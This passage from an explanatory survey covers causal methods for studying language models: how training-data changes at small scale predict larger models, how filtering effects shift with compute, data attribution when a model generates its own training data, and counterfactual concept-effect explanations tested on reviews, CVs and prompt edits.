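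Rankings of 25 corpora, based on models with 150 million parameters, were right for about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors must come from noise between runs. Others occur because one corpus overtakes another as models grow, which a ranking at a single size can't predict. Eight methods that extrapolated trends from several sizes did no better with the same amount of compute.

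How well small models predicted the better corpus depended heavily on the test. They needed very little computing to predict results on easy science questions, but were almost useless for predicting results on a set of yes-or-no questions. On two programming tests, they solved too few problems for their accuracy to be informative, but the probability they gave to the correct answer predicted the better corpus about 80% of the time. A change in the data may therefore affect a small model's probabilities long before the model can answer correctly.

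Wang and colleagues object that the DataDecide models all used preset learning rates instead of rates tuned to each corpus. In their experiments with 23 corpora, small models trained at ordinary learning rates gave rankings that correlated at less than 0.75 with those of larger, tuned models. The correlations exceeded 0.92 when the small models used much lower learning rates. They prove a related result for a simplified network. Very small learning rates make the penalty term in their approximation negligible, so the ranking depends mostly on how well each corpus matches the test text. The largest models in either study had about 1 billion parameters, so neither study shows whether the rankings hold at the size of current leading models.

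A correct ranking is also a poor guide to individual answers. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models with 57 million and 760 million parameters on ten datasets. The average losses of the two sizes were highly correlated across the datasets, although the small models used 175 times less compute. For individual questions, the correlation was high on a test of everyday situations but often weaker on one of reading comprehension. Models with 40 million parameters predicted even average losses poorly on reading comprehension and trivia. A large model might therefore still name Chicago as Obama's birthplace after an edit that stops a small model from doing so.

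### Filtering with more computing power

Some effects of data change predictably with scale. Most developers filter Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, to remove text they consider poor. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that filtering stops helping once a model is large enough and trains for long enough. They applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens, keeping between 2.1% and 50.4% of it, and varied the model size and number of training steps on each version.

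The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse on the unfiltered sample than on most of the filtered ones, however long it trained. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered ones. Part of the reason is that the filtered text repeats more often. One filter, RefinedWeb, keeps 13% of the sample, or about 87 million tokens. A model that trains on 10 billion tokens sees this filtered text about 115 times, but the unfiltered text only about 15 times. The experiment therefore compares a small amount of better text with a larger amount of mixed text, and the model learns less from the better text with each repetition.

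*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found a similar reversal for models trained on captioned images. With little compute, the strictest filter was best and the loosest worst, but with 20 times as much, the order was reversed.

Mohri and colleagues added web documents with their words in random order to the training data. This made the smallest model worse but eventually improved the model with 330 million parameters. A shuffled document about France still contains "Paris" and "France", so a model can learn that they are connected. The team expects false statements to be more harmful, and does not expect a model to learn the right capital from a corpus that repeatedly gives the wrong one. In a brief check of web pages related to exam questions, far more pages supported the correct answer than contradicted it.

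When more text is available, it also takes more computing for the filter to lose its advantage. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but only after about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens. Extrapolating to 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, the team predicts that unfiltered text will overtake filtered text near 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times its estimate for the largest existing training runs. That corpus is 24,000 times larger than any the team tested. The experiments also left out post-training and giving better text more weight.

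Unlike the benefit of a quality filter, the effect of removing a subject altogether grows with scale. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering out a subject makes models improve more slowly on it as computing increases. If loss on that subject fell in proportion to C^−0.10 for ordinary models and C^−0.08 for filtered ones, where C is the amount of computing, an ordinary model would need computing in proportion to only C^0.8 to match a filtered model trained with C. The ratio between the two amounts of computing would grow about 2.5 times with each hundredfold increase in C. Experiments with small models would overestimate the long-run benefit of a quality filter but underestimate how much a subject filter holds a model back.

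### Data that the model generates itself

In all of these experiments, the researcher could choose the model's training text. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes responses to a set of prompts, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) calls this a circular dependency between data and model. Removing one response from an early batch slightly changes the model, and therefore the responses it later learns from.

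*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* distinguishes two ways to measure the effect of that response. Both remove its contribution to training, but a replay then trains on the original later data, while the other method lets the altered model generate new data. The two methods give the same answer with a fixed corpus, but when the model generates its own training data, they can disagree even about whether the effect is positive or negative.

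A small example uses the learning rule from that paper. A model chooses between methods A and B for solving a problem, and both always earn a reward of 1. If p is the probability of choosing A, then after each choice

log-odds of A increase by 1/p if the model chose A, and decrease by 1/(1 − p) if it chose B

The model starts with a probability p = 50% of choosing A. It chooses A, which raises p to 88%. In the second round it chooses B. Because B was unlikely, the reward has a large effect, and p falls to 0.2%. Without the first update, p would have been 50% in the second round, and choosing B would have lowered it to only 12%. In the replay, the early success with A therefore leaves the model less likely to choose A.

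But after that success, the model would choose A again 88% of the time. When the model generates its own data, the first update therefore raises the final probability of A from 50% to 84%, averaged over what the model might do in the second round.

The paper proves that replays can't in general reveal the second kind of effect, even if the researcher replays every possible sequence of later data. Logs are enough in the special case where the model influences future data only through choices whose probabilities the researcher knows. The researcher can then give more weight to sequences that the altered model would have been more likely to produce, provided the original model could have produced them too. This reweighting fails if the model also affects the data in unknown ways, for example if users start asking different questions because of its answers.

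Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, tried to measure how much the newly generated data matters in practice. They follow the small shift in the weights that results from removing one training sample:

shift after a step = A × (shift before the step) + B × (shift at the start of the round)

The matrix A carries the shift through later updates, as in the unrolling formula for ordinary training. B accounts for the change in the data the model generates. To test the estimates, the researchers removed sets of samples from the training of two simulated robots, retrained with newly generated data, and compared the results with the predictions. The rank correlations were 0.191 without B and 0.192 with it for one robot, and 0.218 either way for the other.

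In these tests, which covered only two consecutive rounds, the altered data made almost no difference to the predictions. The paper also proves that the gap between the two estimates grows slowly over many rounds if the learning rate keeps falling. In the example with methods A and B, the model takes very large steps, so an estimate based on small shifts could miss the reversal.

Liu and colleagues found that effects can change sign over time. In a spacecraft-landing game, some samples that seemed harmful at first helped after more rounds of training. A score from a single round can therefore be misleading even if the altered data matters little. For a language model, a researcher can keep the prompts, reward function and seed the same, but must let the model write new responses after the change. Repeating this with many seeds would show whether an early response had a lasting effect or only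 changed the course of one run.

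## Changing how the prompt is generated while the model stays fixed

Someone who can't retrain a model can still change its input. Suppose an employer uses a language model to score CVs, and an applicant wonders whether she would have scored higher if she were a man. Changing "she" to "he" in her CV is easy but may not be enough, because her career might also have gone differently. To allow for this, researchers model the process that generates the input. They change one variable in that process, generate the text again, and compare the language model's predictions for the two texts.

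### The effect of a concept

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined this comparison for image classifiers. A concept here is a property such as whether a picture contains a car. In their structural causal model, concepts produce an image and the image produces a prediction:

concepts = h(ε_C),  X = g(concepts, ε_X),  prediction = f(X)

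X is the image, and ε_C and ε_X are noise. Researchers can compute f exactly, because it is the model they are studying, but they usually have to approximate g, the process that turns concepts into images. For a concept C that is either present or absent, the average effect is

E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)]

This is an average treatment effect with the model's prediction as the outcome.

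An experiment by Goyal and colleagues shows why correlations can't replace intervening on the input. They trained a classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Even so, switching a bar's colour never changed the classifier's prediction, so colour had no effect. But TCAV, a popular method that looks for a concept's direction in the network's internal state, gave colour the maximum importance score of 1.0.

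Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, defined a version for a single text x:

E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

Here u stands for the circumstances that led to x, and c′ is the new value of the concept. For a restaurant review, u would be one customer's visit, and the formula gives how the prediction would have changed if the food had been bad and everything else about the visit had been the same.

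### Total and direct effects

In the CV example, suppose that 10% of men and 40% of women have a gap in their career, and that the model computes

score = 70 − 2 (if a woman) − 20 (if there is a gap)

If the gap can change along with gender, the result is the total effect of being a woman:

−2 − 20 × (0.40 − 0.10) = −8 points

The career gap is a mediator, a variable through which gender affects the score. If the gap stays fixed, the result is the direct effect of gender, which is −2 points.

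The direct effect shows whether the model treats two otherwise identical CVs differently because of gender. The total effect also includes the disadvantage women have because the model penalises gaps. If the employer removed every mention of gender, the direct effect would disappear, but women would still score 6 points lower on average. Whether that is unfair depends on whether a gap is a good reason to mark someone down, which can't be settled by calculating causal effects.

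The total effect also depends on the applicants. If men and women had gaps equally often, the total effect for the same model would be only −2 points. If the model penalised gaps more heavily in women than in men, the direct effect would differ between CVs with a gap and CVs without one.

For a single applicant, the calculation has to take account of whether that person actually had a gap. Suppose each applicant has a hidden number u, drawn evenly from 0 to 1, that stands for circumstances such as health and family. A man has a gap if u is below 0.1, and a woman has one if u is below 0.4. A man with a gap must have u below 0.1, so he would also have had a gap as a woman, and his score would have been 2 points lower. A man without a gap has u above 0.1, which leaves a one-in-three chance that it is below 0.4, so as a woman he would have scored 2 + 20/3, or about 8.7, points lower on average.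 Averaging over all men gives 8 points again.

In arithmetic, the correct answer is the mediator between the numbers in the prompt and the model's answer. Changing "3 apples and 5 apples" to "2 apples and 6 apples" leaves the total at 8, so a model that adds properly shouldn't change its answer. Changing only the 5 to a 6 makes the total 9, so the answer should change. In a good model, the numbers therefore have a large total effect on the answer but no direct effect. *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) used a causal graph to separate these effects in word problems, and also measured the effects of the operation and the wording. Robustness to irrelevant changes did not improve steadily with model size, but the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 Davinci models were far better than the other GPT models tested, both at ignoring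 irrelevant changes and at responding to relevant ones.

### From altered representations to edited reviews

Numbers in a word problem are easy to change, but broader concepts are harder because they affect the whole text. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved et al., 2020) gives the example of a classifier that judges the sentiment of news articles. The classifier may rate an article about Donald Trump as negative because of his name or because of the adjectives journalists use about him. Deleting his name isn't enough to tell which, because the rest of the article still makes clear who it is about.

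Language models at the time could not reliably change only the politician in such an article, so Feder and colleagues altered the model's representation of the text instead. They trained a second copy of BERT to discard information about one concept while keeping information about others they wanted to hold fixed, such as the adjectives. They estimated the concept's effect as the difference between the two copies' predictions. This method works for removing a concept but not for replacing one politician with another, and the extra training can change the model in other ways.

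Abraham and colleagues paid people to edit texts instead. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to change the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise, leaving everything else the same. This produced a collection of 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five other people then rated each text from one to five stars. The table shows the average change in stars when an opinion goes from negative to positive, according to these raters and to a BERT model trained to predict ratings:

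| Aspect | Human raters | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The paper's conclusion that the model has captured the real effects is fair for food and noise, but BERT reacted about 45% more strongly than people did to service and 37% more strongly to ambiance.

The edited reviews mainly served to test other explanation methods, which had to predict how BERT's output would change without seeing the edits. A simple baseline did best. It looked for another real review with the opinions that the edited one would have, and compared BERT's predictions for that review and the original. CausaLM and most of the other methods did worse, although some of them had less information about the intended edit.

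### Letting language models do the rewriting

By 2023, language models could make such edits themselves. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, told a model which concept to change and which confounders to hold fixed. Also holding the mediators fixed gives the direct effect instead of the total effect. On the restaurant reviews, the model's edits predicted the effects of the human edits better than earlier methods. Searching for similar real texts was less accurate but up to 1,000 times faster. Every method improved when the team averaged over several comparison texts.

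Gat and colleagues also propose a minimum standard called order-faithfulness, which requires that if a method ranks one change above another, the first must have the larger true effect. They prove that methods that use only observed data can fail this standard because of a hidden confounder, whereas explanations from approximate counterfactuals meet it whenever the counterfactuals give the right prediction on average. A language model's edits may not satisfy that condition.

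One reason is that language models tend to tidy up whatever they rewrite. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found this when studying reward models, which score responses during the training of chat models. GPT-4o almost always corrected typos, even when they told it to change only the sentiment. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a positive tone and 0.5 for having no typos:

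| Version of the response | Tone | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Yes | 0 |
| Rewrite | Positive | No | 1.5 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Negative | No | 0.5 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite gives an effect of 1.5, which includes the effect of correcting the typo. Reber and colleagues compare the two rewrites instead, which gives the correct value of 1.

This method is provably right on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes can't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must add to the concept's effect without interacting with it. If the rewriter makes responses longer whenever it makes them positive and shorter whenever it makes them negative, the estimate will still include the effect of length.

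### A benchmark with known equations

Human edits are also an imperfect standard, since an editor can only guess what a reviewer would have written after a different meal. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid the guesswork by writing the equations of the causal model themselves. They built three datasets:

| Dataset | Text | What the model predicts | Pairs of texts | Average length |
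|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | Risk of verbal or physical violence | 1,317 | 351 words |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 | 311 words |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Quality of the applicant | 998 | 313 words |

In the CV dataset, gender (G), race (R) and age group (A) affect education (E), which in turn affects work experience, certificates, volunteering and the applicant's quality. The equation for education is

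E = round(0.4 × (R + A + G) + ε), limited to values from 0 to 3

G is 0 for women and 1 for men, and E runs from 0 for high school to 3 for a doctorate. For a woman with R = 1, A = 1 and ε = 0.5, education is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Changing G to 1 while keeping the same noise gives 1.7, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. The program then recalculates everything that depends on education, also with the same noise. The equation treats race as a quantity from 0 to 3. Toker and colleagues say the equations needn't match the real world, because the aim is to test explanations of models.

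GPT-4o turned each set of values into text. Toker's team gave it a made-up persona and a template from a real text, kept both the same for the counterfactual version, and set the temperature to zero to remove random variation. The two versions can still differ in unintended ways. In one of the paper's examples, raising an applicant's socioeconomic status from low to medium also added a claim to have led teams, which could affect a recruiter's judgement. By the paper's definition, the added claim is part of the effect of changing the applicant's status, because GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the text.

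The team tested explanations of five models: three trained on the datasets (DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model) and two used without further training (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o). The table shows how well seven methods explained predictions for single texts. A perfect explanation has an error of 0. The ordering score is 1 if the method always correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect. Without ties, random guessing would score about 0.5.

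| Method | Error | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|
| Match texts by similarity, using DeBERTa trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Match texts by similarity of their predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Match texts whose other predicted concepts are the same | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Match texts by similarity, using a general sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Match texts by similarity, using DeBERTa without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
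| Rewrite the text with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the internal state (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Rewriting, the best method on the restaurant reviews, did worse here than every form of matching. Toker and colleagues argue that its earlier success came from imitating how people edit. But Gemini also had no information about the invented equations, such as the one in which being a man raises education by 0.4, whereas the matching methods could draw on 500 texts from the same process. The result is therefore weak evidence against rewriting where a language model has information about how the concepts are related. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also several generations old.

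The paper reports that the rewriting prompt naming both mediators and confounders worked best, and uses it for the main results. But in the paper's own comparison, a prompt called "Fix All" had a lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and a better ordering score (0.58 against 0.54). The difference is too small to change the overall ranking.

The best method's lead also depends on the model being explained. Its error was 0.16 for DeBERTa, but the method was itself a DeBERTa model trained on the same task. For GPT-4o, its error was 0.48, compared with 0.52 for the next best method. The method that matches all the other concepts holds the mediators fixed, while the benchmark measures total effects, so its good score can't come from making the right causal comparison.

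Toker and colleagues also measured how strongly each model reacted to each concept by adding up the changes in the label probabilities. When an applicant's gender changed, GPT-4o's reaction was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the true quality label. They suggest that developers have trained such models to be less sensitive to demographic traits. The other data give this only mixed support. GPT-4o also reacted weakly to certificates (0.23 against 0.60) and volunteering (0.25 against 0.59), which aren't demographic, and in the nurse interviews it reacted more strongly to race than any other model did. Gender affects the CVs partly through education, so we can't tell from these figures how much of GPT-4o's reaction was to gender itself.

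### Holding the sampling noise fixed

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, although setting the temperature to zero avoids this. If a model gives a different answer after an edit to the prompt, the change may come from the edit or from the random choice of words. To answer a counterfactual question about one particular output, researchers have to hold the randomness fixed.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, do this with a standard construction called the Gumbel-max trick. A language model gives each possible token v a score, and random noise U_v decides between them:

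next token = the v with the largest score_v + U_v

If the noise terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, each token has the highest total with exactly the probability the model assigns it. Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.6 and "Honolulu" 0.4. Their scores are the log-probabilities, −0.51 and −0.92. If the noise is 0.2 for Chicago and 1.0 for Honolulu, the totals are −0.31 and 0.08, and the model writes "Honolulu". If an edit to the prompt had raised Chicago's probability to 0.8, the same noise would have given totals of −0.02 and −0.61, and the model would have written "Chicago".

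Usually only the text is available, not the noise that produced it. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore drew random noise values that would have produced the observed text, and used them to generate the counterfactual. They applied this to changes in the model instead of the prompt. After an edit intended to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome, 54.6% of the counterfactual sentences placed it in Rome and the rest still placed it in Paris. Other details often changed too, such as the museum's founding date.

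The construction is an assumption, because other ways of choosing tokens give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. Suppose an edit changes the probabilities of three tokens as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| After the edit | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Before the edit, the model wrote B. Under the Gumbel construction it would certainly have written B after the edit too, because B's probability rose by a larger factor than any other. But a program could draw one number between 0 and 1 and give A, B and C consecutive stretches of that range. B originally covers 0.5 to 0.8. After the edit B covers 0.2 to 0.7 and C covers 0.7 to 1, so the model would have had a one-in-three chance of writing C. We can't tell from observed texts which answer is right. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their causal model isn't unique, and defend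 it as simple and consistent with a classic psychological theory of choice.

Holding token noise fixed can also preserve the label of a choice instead of its meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) describes a text game in which a model meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. Fixing the noise makes the model more likely to pick "2" again, although its first choice was the cautious one. Pona and colleagues instead hold the meaning of the choice fixed, in this case caution, but someone has to decide which aspects of that meaning matter.

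### Testing explanations with prompt edits

If researchers only want to know how often a model does something, they can sample many responses instead of fixing the noise. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Would This Change Your Answer?* to test explanations of unexpected behaviour. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and sampled 30 responses to each. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looked for unexpected behaviour and ran 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred.

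In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 responses. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Trying several names matters because a single edit could have worked for some unrelated reason.

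Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into questions about whether an edit would change a behaviour. They counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changed the rate by at most 15. They left out the cases in between, which avoids many wrong labels because the standard error of a difference can be as high as 13 points with 30 responses per prompt.

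Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to predict the results from the original conversation, with or without tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable descriptions. None of the three tools improved its predictions, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar results. The descriptions from one tool usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit had an effect.

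Training models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour worked better, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of prompts. But a second model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well, so the training didn't seem to give models special insight into themselves.

The team removed cases with no coherent cause, such as a story's main character changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. The results therefore apply to behaviour that a clean edit can explain. Behaviour that depends on many features of a prompt at once may be much harder to explain.

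### When the assumed process is wrong

Karvonen's experiments need no causal graph because they measure the effect of a specific edit, but estimating a total effect does require one. In the invented CV example, a researcher who left out the arrow from gender to career gaps would find a total effect of −2 points instead of −8.

Even the right graph may not be enough to answer a question about one person. Suppose women have a gap when the hidden number u is above 0.6, while men still have one when it is below 0.1. The shares with gaps are still 40% and 10%, and the average effect is still −8 points. But a man with a gap has u below 0.1, so as a woman he would have had no gap and scored 18 points higher. Under the original equation, he would have scored 2 points lower. Data on how many men and women have gaps can't distinguish the two equations.

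*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving a range of answers in such cases, covering every set of equations that fits the data. It also keeps the causal model of the concepts separate from the step that turns concepts into an input and from the model being explained. An error in the causal model or in that step can make an explanation wrong, even when the researcher can run the explained model perfectly. An explanation also holds only for the chosen list of concepts. If the list leaves out career gaps, their effect may appear to be an effect of gender or age.

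### From the prompt back to the training data

Like any test that changes only the prompt, a concept effect can't show which training data caused the response. Gemma might have learned to rely on parameter names because most functions with "max" and "min" in its training code return numbers in that range. To test this, researchers would have to change that code and retrain the model, as Nadkarni's team did with pronouns to study gender bias.

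Karvonen and colleagues explicitly exclude training data from what their explanations cover. They also mention a case from earlier research in which a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its fine-tuning data included prompts that had been translated into English with responses left in the original language. Editing the prompt could have shown which features of it triggered the Russian answer, but finding the mismatched pairs required looking at the training data.
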